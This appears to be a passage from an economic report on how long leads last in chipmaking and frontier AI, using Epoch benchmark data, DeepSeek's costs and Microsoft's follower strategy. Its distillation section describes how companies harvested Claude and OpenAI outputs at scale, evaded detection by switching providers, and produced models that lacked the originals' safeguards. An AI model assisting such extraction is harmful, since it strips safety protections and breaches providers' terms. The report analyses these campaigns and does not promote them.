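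Looser rules could let outsiders get nearly the same benefits as members, which would give companies less reason to join and pay, as the president of the market research company VLSI Research warned GAO. Sematech also limited membership to American-owned companies. In 1988 it rejected a Japanese applicant with operations in the United States. Irwin and Klenow identify the applicant as Hitachi, while Flamm and Wang identify it as NEC.

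The ten outsiders told GAO that they had benefited only slightly, if at all, from Sematech's research. Five of them still thought Sematech was making the American industry at least moderately more competitive.

### A shared timetable

The members also planned the industry's future technology together. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the chipmakers' trade body, published a national technology roadmap listing what chipmakers would need and when. As *Length and Dimensional Measurements at NIST* describes, chipmakers were working with features of 250 nanometres (billionths of a metre) in the late 1990s, and the roadmap put the 130-nanometre generation in 2003. Factories would then have to control the width of a key part of each transistor to within 10 nanometres instead of 20, and measure it with an error of 2 nanometres instead of 4.

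These targets were useful to companies that had no part in making chips. An equipment maker has to start work on a machine years before it can sell it, and a chipmaker can't use one advanced machine until the rest of its production line is ready. With a common date, many suppliers could prepare for the same generation. NIST, the government's measurement laboratory, later used the 2005 edition to check whether it could meet the industry's needs, according to *Will Future Measurement Needs of the Semiconductor Industry Be Met?*

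The association and Sematech made the roadmap international with the 1999 edition. Participants could work on the needs it listed "as they may desire", according to *Technology Roadmaps for Compound Semiconductors*. They did not have to meet its dates, choose a particular solution or show each other their designs. They could also move faster than the roadmap.

The shared timetable did not require companies to hold back. A chipmaker that expected its rivals to have the next generation of machines by a certain year had good reason to be ready by then. Sematech's 1992 plan aimed to shorten the time between generations. Such a timetable is easier to keep than an agreement among AI companies to slow development. A chipmaker that missed the roadmap's dates would usually lose business, while an AI company could gain by breaking the agreement.

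## The contest since GPT-4 and how long a lead lasts

Sematech's members could plan years ahead because they knew roughly when the next generation of chips was due. Frontier AI developers have no shared timetable, and each new record has usually stood for only a few weeks. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and its rivals took about a year to match it. Since then, Anthropic and Google have each overtaken OpenAI more than once.

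Most of the evidence on these leads comes from Epoch AI, a research group that combines scores from many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). No single benchmark covers the whole period. According to Epoch AI, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning the best models score too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish them.

### How the index works

Models don't all take the same tests, so a simple average would favour those that took easy ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, describes a way to put models and benchmarks on one scale. The method resembles one from educational testing, where pupils may sit exams of different difficulty.

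In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a. The model's expected score on the benchmark is:

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise with capability. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. Epoch estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the known scores, and gives a 90% range for each model. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to qualify.

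Epoch AI sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 on its index and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. The points have no natural unit, but Epoch notes that when the index launched, a 5-point gain went with roughly a doubling of the "time horizon" measured by the research group METR. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes with 50% success, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. On that basis, a model with a 2-point lead can handle tasks about a third longer, and one with an 8-point lead can handle tasks about three times as long.

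Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives separate scores for fields such as mathematics and software engineering. A specialised model can be excellent in its own field and still have a low general ECI.

### Seventeen records

GPT-4 had the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for roughly a year, according to Epoch AI. The next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported in mid-2026 that the lead had changed 17 times since February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4. The median lead lasted about seven weeks.

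That figure is for models, not companies. A later Epoch AI list of record-setting models, with data to 1 September 2026, also has 17 records after GPT-4, but in eight of them OpenAI overtook itself, so the lead passed from one company to another only nine times. Between April 2024 and June 2026, OpenAI held the record four times, for 72, 200, 216 and 180 days. Anthropic held it twice, for 40 and 84 days, and Google twice, for 16 and 23 days. OpenAI therefore held the record for about 80% of the time between Claude 3 Opus and Anthropic's most recent record, in June 2026. The median of these eight spells was about 11 weeks.

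Many of the records were also close. Claude 3 Opus ended GPT-4's year in front with a score of 126.5 against 126.2, and the 90% range for each covers several points. The typical record beat the one before by about 2 points, while recent scores are uncertain by 2 or 3 points either way. Nobody can be sure of the exact day a lead ended when the ranges overlap, though overlap doesn't prove a tie, because errors in the benchmarks can push two models' scores in the same direction.

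Scores also change when Epoch AI adds new results and recalculates. In the data it used for an analysis up to May 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 156.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex 155.9, which would have put Google in front for two weeks in February and March. In the September data, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score is 154.6, and it never led.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 holds the most recent record in the September data. It took the lead in June 2026, by one point over OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro according to the news site ProPakistani, and was still ahead on 1 September, 12 weeks later. A later FutureSearch forecast describes new releases every two to six weeks and treats even a four-week lead as hard to achieve.

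The frontier has been moving faster. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Since then the highest ECI has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without this ability. The average rate from the first record to the latest is almost 15 points a year. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found a 90% speed-up starting in April 2024, so the start date is uncertain by some months.

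Frequent releases shorten leads even if nobody copies faster. At a rate of 14 points a year, a 2-point improvement takes about seven weeks. If companies saved up their improvements and released them twice a year, each record would stand longer, although the companies would be no further apart.

GPT-4's lead was different because the gap was large. GPT-4 scored 126.2. Google's PaLM 2, released two months later, scored 114.7, and Anthropic's Claude 2, released two months after that, scored 119.5.

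### How far behind the followers are

The catch-up lag is the time a follower takes to match a level of capability after the leader reaches it. The table lists the best model from each of eight companies in Epoch's September data and converts the difference in scores into months at 14 points a year.

| Company | Best model | Released | ECI | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | – |
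| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 0.7 |
| Moonshot (China) | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | 4.4 |
| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 2026 | 157.1 | 4.6 |
| Alibaba (China) | Qwen 3.8 Max | August 2026 | 156.4 | 5.2 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | 156.2 | 5.4 |
| DeepSeek (China) | DeepSeek V4 Pro | August 2026 | 155.2 | 6.3 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | August 2026 | 155.2 | 6.3 |

Two companies were almost level, and the other six were four to six months behind them. Google may have been closer than the table suggests, since Flash models are its smaller, cheaper ones.

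Open-weight models are those whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Epoch AI found that between January and late May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months and 8 points behind the best closed ones. Its earlier study found a lag of three months and about 7 points for January 2023 to October 2025. Frontier capability takes longer to reach home computers, but Epoch found that it does so within a year.

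Epoch AI found that Chinese models have lagged the frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Every model at the frontier in that period was American. The longest lag, 14 months, was behind GPT-4, which a Chinese model matched in May 2024. Epoch's data for this study end in December 2025, when no Chinese model had yet passed OpenAI's o3, released that April.

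The lag grows by a day every day until a follower releases something better, and then drops at once. By the same method, applied to the September data, Chinese models were about seven months behind on 15 July 2026. The next day Moonshot released Kimi K3, and the lag fell to just over four months. By 1 September it had grown back to almost six. An average is therefore more useful than any single day's figure, which depends heavily on who has just released a model.

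Epoch measured open-weight and Chinese models over different periods and with different rules for deciding when a follower had caught up, so its results don't show that open-weight models are three months ahead of Chinese ones. The two groups also largely overlap, since nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight.

### Four months or six

The two open-weight figures for 2026 seem inconsistent. At 14 or 15 points a year, the frontier takes 6.4 to 6.9 months to gain 8 points, but Epoch reports a lag of four months.

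The difference comes from what Epoch counts as catching up. Epoch repeatedly draws random samples of the benchmark results and recalculates every model's score. A follower has caught up with an older record-holder if it scores higher in at least 5% of these recalculations, so a model that is probably worse can count as level. When Epoch required the follower's main estimate to be higher, the lag rose to six months. The small remaining difference probably arises because records come in jumps, while the conversion assumes steady progress.

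Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, one of the strongest open-weight models in May 2026, shows how much the rule matters. It scored 151.6. On the stricter rule it was just over six months behind on 28 May, because Gemini 3 Pro had set a record of 153.5 on 18 November 2025. If the recalculations couldn't clearly separate Kimi K2.6 from Gemini 3 Pro or from the next record-holder, GPT-5.2 Pro, at 154.2, its score would have matched the frontier until GPT-5.3 Codex came out on 5 February, and its lag would have been less than four months.

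Under the looser rule, noisier benchmarks shorten the measured lag even if the models haven't changed, because they make it harder to show that one model is better than another. Four months is therefore better read as a minimum, with six months as the best estimate.

### Why rivals catch up quickly

Reasoning models are the clearest case of rivals catching up with a new idea. OpenAI released o1-preview, which has an ECI of 135.8, on 12 September 2024. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking on 19 December, DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, and Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in late February. All three scored higher than o1-preview, though Google's score was only slightly higher and came from an updated January version. Only Claude 3.7 Sonnet came close to the full o1, which OpenAI had released in December.

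For the products Mansfield studied, copying took about 70% as long as the original innovation. Google followed o1-preview after 14 weeks, so at that ratio OpenAI would have needed only about 20 weeks to develop it. If OpenAI needed longer, then either Google copied unusually quickly or it was already working on the same idea, and the release dates aren't enough to determine which.

An announcement can help rivals even if it contains no technical detail. OpenAI published o1's results but said little about how it had trained the model. Rivals still learned that the approach worked, which made investing in it less risky.

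AI companies can all build on the same published research. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind almost all large language models, in 2017, and OpenAI built GPT-4 on it. When DeepSeek released R1, it described how it had trained the model. Shared research therefore better explains why so many companies are close to the frontier than why OpenAI and Anthropic were ahead of the rest in September 2026.

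Employees know things that companies don't publish, including which experiments failed. As in the disk drive industry, some of them leave to start rivals. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and it took the lead for the first time three years later. OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati, founded Thinking Machines in 2025. The better of the two models it released in July 2026 scored 150.2, about the same as GPT-5 scored 11 months earlier. Experienced staff can evidently bring a new company within a year of the frontier. Closing the remaining gap seems to take more time or money, though two companies are too few to be sure.

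Similar hardware only partly explains why rivals catch up. Many of these companies train on Nvidia chips, so a rival with enough money can buy much the same equipment, but a company can match the leader's equipment without taking the lead, and can follow with less. Epoch estimates that xAI used more than seven times as much computation to train Grok 4 as OpenAI used for GPT-5, yet Grok 4 scored 147.4 and GPT-5 scored 150. Moonshot used less than a tenth as much as OpenAI for Kimi K2.5, which scored 148.2 less than six months after GPT-5. The estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative, but the differences are large. Followers can also save computation through distillation, which means training on a stronger model's outputs.

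Some of the turnover would happen even if no company copied another. If four equally good companies each released two models a year, evenly spaced, and each new model were slightly better than all earlier ones, the record would change hands every six and a half weeks. This is close to the median that Epoch found, although in reality OpenAI set most of the records.

### What public scores can miss

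The followers may be further behind than their public benchmark scores suggest. Epoch reports evidence that open-weight models do worse than closed models on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't see. A plausible reason is that open-weight developers tune their models more aggressively for public tests. Closed-model companies can do the same, so the effect on the measured gap depends on how much more the followers do it, which Epoch doesn't quantify.

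Saturation causes a different problem. According to the formula, improving from an ECI of 145 to 150 raises a model's expected score on ARC-AGI from 48% to 72%. Improving from 160 to 165 raises it only from 96% to 98%, a difference that a few faulty questions could hide. Harder benchmarks solve this for a while, but when a leader is ahead of all the available tests, nobody can measure its lead well. Claude Fable 5's 90% range is almost twice as wide as GPT-5 Pro's, partly because Fable's score is further from those of the models that set the scale.

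Companies also don't release everything they have. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro held the record for 16 days in 2025, until OpenAI released o3 on 16 April. According to Epoch's records, OpenAI had already announced o3 on 20 December 2024, three days after releasing o1. The released version may have been better than the announced one, but Google probably led only in products on sale, not in what either company could build.

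Anthropic did something similar in 2026. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Anthropic announced in April that Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities on its own. Selected partners were already using it to find and fix bugs before any public release. OpenAI held the public ECI record at the time.

Unreleased models could make the real leads longer or shorter than those between public models. A lead is longer than it appears if the leader is holding back its best model, and it may already be gone if a follower is doing so. Outsiders usually find out only when a company announces or releases a model.

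### Months instead of years

Leads in the older industries lasted much longer. Half of the post-war pioneers that Golder and Tellis studied were still ahead after about five years. Established disk drive makers that adopted a new drive size did so about two years after the newcomers, and chipmakers expected the move from 250-nanometre to 130-nanometre features to take around five years.

Product generations in those industries were also longer, so comparing leads in months can be misleading. The first 3.5-inch drives went on sale in 1983, and Igami's data on them run to 1998. A company that was two years late missed about a seventh of that period. OpenAI took 29 months to go from GPT-4 to GPT-5, so a follower six months behind missed about a fifth of that time. By that measure, open-weight followers are no closer to the leader than the slower disk drive makers were. The comparison is rough,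 because OpenAI released several better models between GPT-4 and GPT-5, but it suggests that AI leads are short mainly because the industry moves faster.

A short lead can still be worth having if customers pay enough during it. But Epoch found that the price of a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, so a company that wants to charge high prices has to keep improving its models.

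In the worked example, the leader needs a 3.5-month lead to do as well as a follower that pays 65% of the original cost. The median company's time at the top of the ECI was only about two and a half months, so the leader would do worse than its closest rival. It would do better than an open-weight follower six months behind. But if the follower pays only 40% of the original cost, the leader needs a six-month lead to break even and loses this advantage too.

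## DeepSeek and the cost of catching up

Whether a short lead is worth the cost depends on how much less a follower spends to match the leader. The best-known figure for a follower's spending comes from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company financed by the hedge fund High-Flyer. In December 2024 DeepSeek released the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 and put its training cost at $5.576 million. Estimates for GPT-4 range from $50 million to $100 million, according to the survey *LLMs4All* (2025).

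In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 did about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which OpenAI and Anthropic had released in mid-2024. DeepSeek released its reasoning model, R1, in January 2025 and an improved V3 in March. In 2026 it released a preview of V4 in two sizes, V4-Pro and the smaller V4-Flash. DeepSeek estimated in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that V4-Pro trailed the leading models by about three to six months.

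### What the $5.6 million covers

DeepSeek calculated the figure by multiplying 2.788 million hours of computing time on Nvidia's H800 chips by an assumed rent of $2 an hour, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). About 96% of that time went to pre-training, in which V3 learned to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in 14.8 trillion tokens of text. Teaching V3 to handle longer texts cost $238,000, and post-training, which turns the raw model into a usable assistant, cost $10,000.

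The reported GPU-hours are plausible for a mixture-of-experts model like V3, which has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. General formulas in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) predict about 2.5 million hours for such a run. This estimate relies on the sizes DeepSeek published, so it can't reveal any runs DeepSeek didn't count. Meta needed 30.84 million hours on a better chip to train Llama 3.1 405B, which was no stronger than V3, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025).

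DeepSeek itself warned that the figure covers only the official training run. It leaves out earlier research and the experiments on designs, methods and data that DeepSeek used to decide what to build. The figure is hours multiplied by rent, so it also leaves out salaries and any data DeepSeek bought. V3 learned some of its reasoning from DeepSeek's R1 models, and the $10,000 for post-training doesn't include the cost of making them.

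The $5.6 million figure for V3 also excludes the price of the chips. At $2 an hour each, the 2,048 chips in DeepSeek's cluster cost about $98,000 a day to rent. If each chip cost $30,000, buying them all would cost about $61 million. Charging V3 only for the hours it used is reasonable, because DeepSeek could use the same chips for many other runs. But a company that wanted to repeat the project could start with $5.6 million only if someone was willing to rent it the chips.

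Some training runs also go wrong. DeepSeek pre-trained V3 without ever having to go back to an earlier saved copy and repeat work. During V4's training, however, the error rate sometimes jumped, and going back to a saved copy didn't stop the jumps from recurring. DeepSeek found two fixes, one of which slowed training by about 20% while it was switched on.

Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters a model uses per token multiplied by the number of tokens it learns from. V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters per token and learned from 33 trillion tokens, so its pre-training took about three times as much computation as V3's. At V3's cost per operation, V4-Pro's pre-training would cost roughly $16 million. V4-Flash took about a quarter less computation than V3, but in DeepSeek's internal tests its raw version beat that of V3.2, a later model the same size as V3, on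 most benchmarks.

### Which costs a follower avoids

A follower doesn't save the same share of every part of the leader's bill.

| Part of the leader's bill | What a follower saves |
|---|---|
| Finding out which ideas work | Most of it, if the leader's products or papers reveal the answer |
| Experiments and failed runs | Some, because it can skip known dead ends but must still fit the method to its own model |
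| Training data | Some, if it can learn from a stronger model's answers |
| Final training run | Much of it, if better methods have become available since |
| Chips | Some, because it needs fewer of them |
| Salaries | Little |
| Running the model for customers | Nothing directly |

According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, DeepSeek's chief executive said that the company had never been short of money and that its problem was American bans on exporting advanced chips. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the think tank CNAS, describes distillation as one of the ways Chinese developers have tried to overcome the chip shortage.

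### How distillation works

The developer first collects questions or tasks of the kind it wants its model, the student, to handle. It sends them to a stronger model, the teacher, and saves the answers. It then throws out answers that are wrong, repetitive or badly written, often using software tests or another model to judge them. Finally, it fine-tunes the student, which means continuing its training on the remaining examples.

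In one case from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with another OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to further train an Alibaba model. Reuters found the case in a review of more than 300 Chinese documents, and The Straits Times published the report as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

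Fine-tuning raises the probability that the student gives to each token in the teacher's answer. The usual measure of error on a token is −ln(p), where p is that probability. If training raises p from 10% to 50%, the error falls from 2.3 to 0.7.

A company that owns the teacher model can train a student more effectively than an outsider who buys the teacher's answers. For example, the teacher might give "so" a 60% chance of being the next word, "therefore" 30% and "because" 10%. The outsider sees only one of these words, while the owner sees all three probabilities and can train the student to match them. For V4, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for fields such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to match their probabilities.

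Reasoning traces are the steps a reasoning model writes out before it answers, and they are more useful for distillation than the answers. If the answer to a mathematics problem is 42, the student model has only a token or two to learn from, whereas a 2,000-token trace shows it how to split up the problem, check a step and abandon a wrong approach, which it can also do on other problems. This is why AI companies often show customers a summary instead of the full trace.

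A teacher model can also grade the student model's answers. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, which gave DeepSeek scores to use in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its better attempts.

### What the student learns

Early attempts to imitate ChatGPT had disappointing results. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers. The imitations mostly learned ChatGPT's style. People rated them about as highly as ChatGPT, but tests of ability showed that they had closed little or none of the gap, except on tasks like those in their training examples.

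In its paper on R1, DeepSeek compared two ways of improving a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. One copy was trained on R1's reasoning traces, a form of distillation, and the other was trained with reinforcement learning instead. On a 2024 mathematics competition for strong school students, the first copy solved about 73% of the problems and the second about 47%. DeepSeek concluded that distillation was cheap and effective, but that going beyond the best existing models would probably still take larger models and more reinforcement learning.

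Factual knowledge seems to depend more on the student's size. In DeepSeek's tests, V4-Flash could match V4-Pro on reasoning if it was allowed to reason for longer, but it did worse on tests of knowledge. On one test of short factual questions, the raw version of V4-Flash scored 30% and the raw version of V4-Pro scored 55%, though they were trained on almost the same amount of text. A small model can learn a method from a few thousand examples, but it can store fewer facts than a large one.

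Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports two further results from the company's own experiments. Distilled models improved in fields that the training examples hardly covered, including dangerous ones such as biology and hacking, and Claude's safeguards didn't carry over to them. Anthropic gives no figures for either result and has a commercial interest in showing that distillation is dangerous. The second result is easy to believe, though, since a distiller collecting useful answers has no reason to keep the refusals.

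### The accusations

American companies began complaining about distillation soon after R1 came out. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, publicly accused DeepSeek of it in January 2025, according to Wildeford's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*. In February 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all published evidence of campaigns by Chinese companies. Anthropic gave the most detail, first in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) and again in September. It counts one request to Claude and the reply as an exchange.

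| Company | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | – | 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000, 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no figure |
| SenseTime | – | no figure |

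Anthropic says it traced the February campaigns through technical records of the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When the company released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved almost half its requests to that model within 24 hours.

The counts don't show how much training data each company obtained. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek sent some of their own customers' requests to Claude, passed off its answers as their own and collected exchanges for training. But it doesn't say what share of these exchanges either company kept, only that Moonshot saved at least some. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up data it already had.

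If an exchange averages 2,000 tokens, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges come to about 300 billion tokens, or 2% of the text V3 was trained on. Distillation on that scale can't replace pre-training, but it could make a large difference in post-training. DeepSeek used only about 800,000 examples to distill R1 into smaller models.

On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). It linked the activity to more than 15,000 users and attributed a core group of them to people connected with Moonshot. In October, the technology news site The Information cited anonymous sources who said DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, to train their latest models. According to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*, no independent party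 has published server logs, account records or training data that would confirm the claims, and Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation.

American officials have mostly sided with the American companies. On 8 September, the National Security Agency and other agencies accused six Chinese companies of model distillation, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). Others in the American industry have been more cautious. In July, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would not confirm that Moonshot had used distillation to make Kimi K3, and Nvidia's chief executive praised Chinese open models, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*. Nvidia also has a commercial interest, since it sells chips to companies that run those models.

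The main Chinese reply is that everyone distils. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, former head of a research institute at SenseTime, who called the accusation against Alibaba an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Anthropic agrees that distillation is a normal technique, which AI companies routinely use to make cheaper versions of their own models. It objects to companies doing it secretly, on a large scale and without permission. Tian's reply doesn't address that objection, and Anthropic later added SenseTime to its list.

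### What the leaders can do about it

Distillation is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict customers from using their models' answers to build competing models. The disputes are therefore mainly about breach of contract, and no court has ruled on the allegations. Contracts are hard to enforce against a foreign company that used somebody else's name.

The American government could do more. In July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against companies whose distillation amounts to theft, and said they could go on the Entity List, which restricts the sale of American technology to the companies it names. Commerce officials raised the issue with Chinese regulators the same month. The Chinese side said it was open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no firm commitment, according to an American official. China has since warned of countermeasures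 if the United States tries to constrain its models, according to *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026).

The AI companies have also changed their products. Anthropic uses software to detect and block requests that follow patterns typical of distillation. It also has Claude summarise its reasoning, requires some customers to prove their identity, and shares warning signs with other AI companies. Anthropic says early evidence suggests these measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%.

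Sources quoted by The Information said the Chinese companies then turned to OpenAI, whose defences they considered weaker. If that is right, when one leading company tightens its defences, distillers mainly move to another, and each company has less reason to pay for protection that its rivals don't match. Distillers can also buy transcripts of other people's conversations with a model, which is harder to stop than suspicious requests.

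The surest protection against distillation is not to sell the model. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the public can't use. But a model that nobody can buy earns much less. Teece argues that inventors can keep their profits if their method stays secret. An AI company can keep its training method secret, but rivals can still train on the answers it sells.

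### How fast catching up gets cheaper

A follower that never used a leader's model would still pay less than the leader did, because training methods and data improve. Researchers measure this progress by how much less computation is needed to reach a fixed level of capability. Ho and colleagues (2024) found that this computation fell about threefold each year between 2012 and 2023. They studied only pre-training, so their estimate leaves out most of the gains from distillation and reasoning.

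Later estimates are higher. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, covers models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of capability, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less computation than any before them. The lines imply that the computation needed fell by a factor of 16 or 60 a year, depending on how the slopes are averaged.

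| Estimate | Yearly fall in computation | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, pre-training only | 3 times | – |
| Epoch AI newsletter, one researcher's guess | 10 times | 2 to 50 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 10 times (median) | 2 to 400 |
| MIRI, expected over the next year | 20 times | 2 to 200 |

The ranges are wide because each line rests on only a few models. A researcher noted in an Epoch AI newsletter that one line implied a 30,000-fold fall per year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes its own direct estimate as quite unreliable.

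The estimated rate of progress also depends on the model chosen as the starting point. V3 matched Llama 3.1 five months after Meta released it, using 11 times fewer chip hours. This is probably because Llama 3.1 used a lot of computation for what it could do, which made it easy to match. Treating the whole gap as progress would imply that the computation needed for a given capability falls more than 300-fold a year.

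The Epoch researcher also doubts that better algorithms can explain a tenfold fall each year. GPT-2 and V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate V3 would have to be about a million times more efficient, though their designs are not that different. He thinks much of the gain comes from better data, including text written by stronger models. DistilBERT, an early model distilled from a larger one, kept 97% of the larger model's ability with 3% of the computation.

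Some of the gain may also be available only to large companies. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that an older design needed 6 times as much computation as the transformer in small training runs and 26 times as much in runs 30 times larger. If savings grow with scale in this way, a follower with few chips would save less than the average. But the experiments were far smaller than any commercial training run, so the pattern may not continue at commercial scale.

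For a follower's costs, 10 times a year is a reasonable middle estimate because it includes the post-training that followers rely on. Suppose a leader spends $100 million on a model: $30 million for the final run, $50 million for experiments and failed runs, and $20 million for salaries and data. A follower that starts a year later needs half as many experiments, and better methods make each one cheaper by the same factor as the final run. Its salaries and data cost the same as the leader's.

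| Cost in $ millions | Leader | Follower, 3 times a year | Follower, 10 times a year | Follower, 20 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final run | 30 | 10 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Experiments and failed runs | 50 | 8.3 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| Salaries and data | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 38.3 | 25.5 | 22.8 |

If the cost of a training run falls 10-fold a year, the follower's final run costs $3 million but its whole project costs $25.5 million. A 20-fold fall would barely change the total, because most of the remaining cost is salaries and data. Either way, the follower pays a much smaller share of the first developer's cost than the 65% that Mansfield found for ordinary products.

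Waiting still costs a follower sales. In the earlier example, where a market yields 10 a month for 36 months, a follower six months behind would pay about 37 and earn slightly more profit than the leader. Waiting another six months would save it about 12 but lose it 30 in sales.

A follower's costs also rise every year. The computation used for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A company that stays a year behind therefore has to match a model that used about five times as much computation as the one it matched the year before. Better methods let it match each model with less computation than the leader used, but its own computation still has to grow fivefold a year.

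DeepSeek seems to have managed with less pre-training computation. V4-Pro's pre-training used about three times as much as V3's did roughly a year and a half earlier, while fivefold annual growth would have meant about 11 times as much. Either DeepSeek's methods improved faster than average, or it made up the difference in post-training, where it could also learn from other companies' models.

### Do followers need the leaders to keep spending?

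An American official told Reuters that Washington sees large-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying that engineering, algorithms, data and model design also mattered. Neither side has published an estimate of how much of the progress came from distillation.

DeepSeek's technical reports partly support the second view. They describe original work, including a way to spread tasks evenly across a mixture of experts and ways to cut the memory a model needs for long texts. Leaders can copy these ideas, so knowledge also flows from followers to leaders. V4's specialist teachers were DeepSeek's own models, though Anthropic's evidence suggests that some of the material used to build DeepSeek's models came from Claude.

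The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers who distilled o1 warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for breakthroughs by others. A distilled model can sometimes outperform its teacher, for example if it learns from several teachers or is trained further with reinforcement learning. But somebody still has to pay for the experiments that identify which new approaches are worth copying, and followers save the most money by skipping those experiments.

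If the leaders stopped spending, followers could keep learning from the models already on sale, and at their current speed most would catch up within about six months. After that, they would have to fund their own failed experiments. Progress would probably slow, but by how much depends on the share of followers' gains that comes from the leaders, which nobody has measured.

Anthropic's new defences are a poor test of how heavily Chinese companies depended on Claude. If they depended on it heavily, their models should have fallen further behind once they lost most of their access to its reasoning, but the companies reportedly switched to GPT-6 Astra and may have trained on its outputs instead.

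## Microsoft, Apple, Meta and xAI as followers

DeepSeek was short of chips, so it had little choice about how to catch up. Microsoft, Apple, Meta and xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, could all afford more chips but still spent long periods behind the leaders. Only Microsoft described trailing as a strategy, and it changed its mind within a year.

### Microsoft's "very tight second"

In April 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, told CNBC that the company's strategy was to "play a very tight second", which he called "off-frontier". According to NBC San Diego's *Microsoft AI chief Suleyman sees advantage in building models* (2025), he argued that models three or six months behind the best would cost less and let Microsoft concentrate on particular uses. Building the best model first was very expensive and would duplicate the work of OpenAI, in which Microsoft had invested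 $13.75 billion.

Only the models Microsoft built itself were behind the frontier. Its customers barely noticed the delay, because Microsoft also sold them OpenAI's models under licence. After OpenAI introduced its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, Microsoft added a similar feature to its Copilot assistant within weeks.

Microsoft's contract with OpenAI also barred it from doing its own research on artificial general intelligence (AI as capable as a person at most mental work) and capped the size of the models it could train, according to *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025). Suleyman later called the cap "a big limitation" for a company of Microsoft's scale. His economic argument for waiting may still have been right, but in April 2025 the contract would have stopped him from acting on the opposite conclusion.

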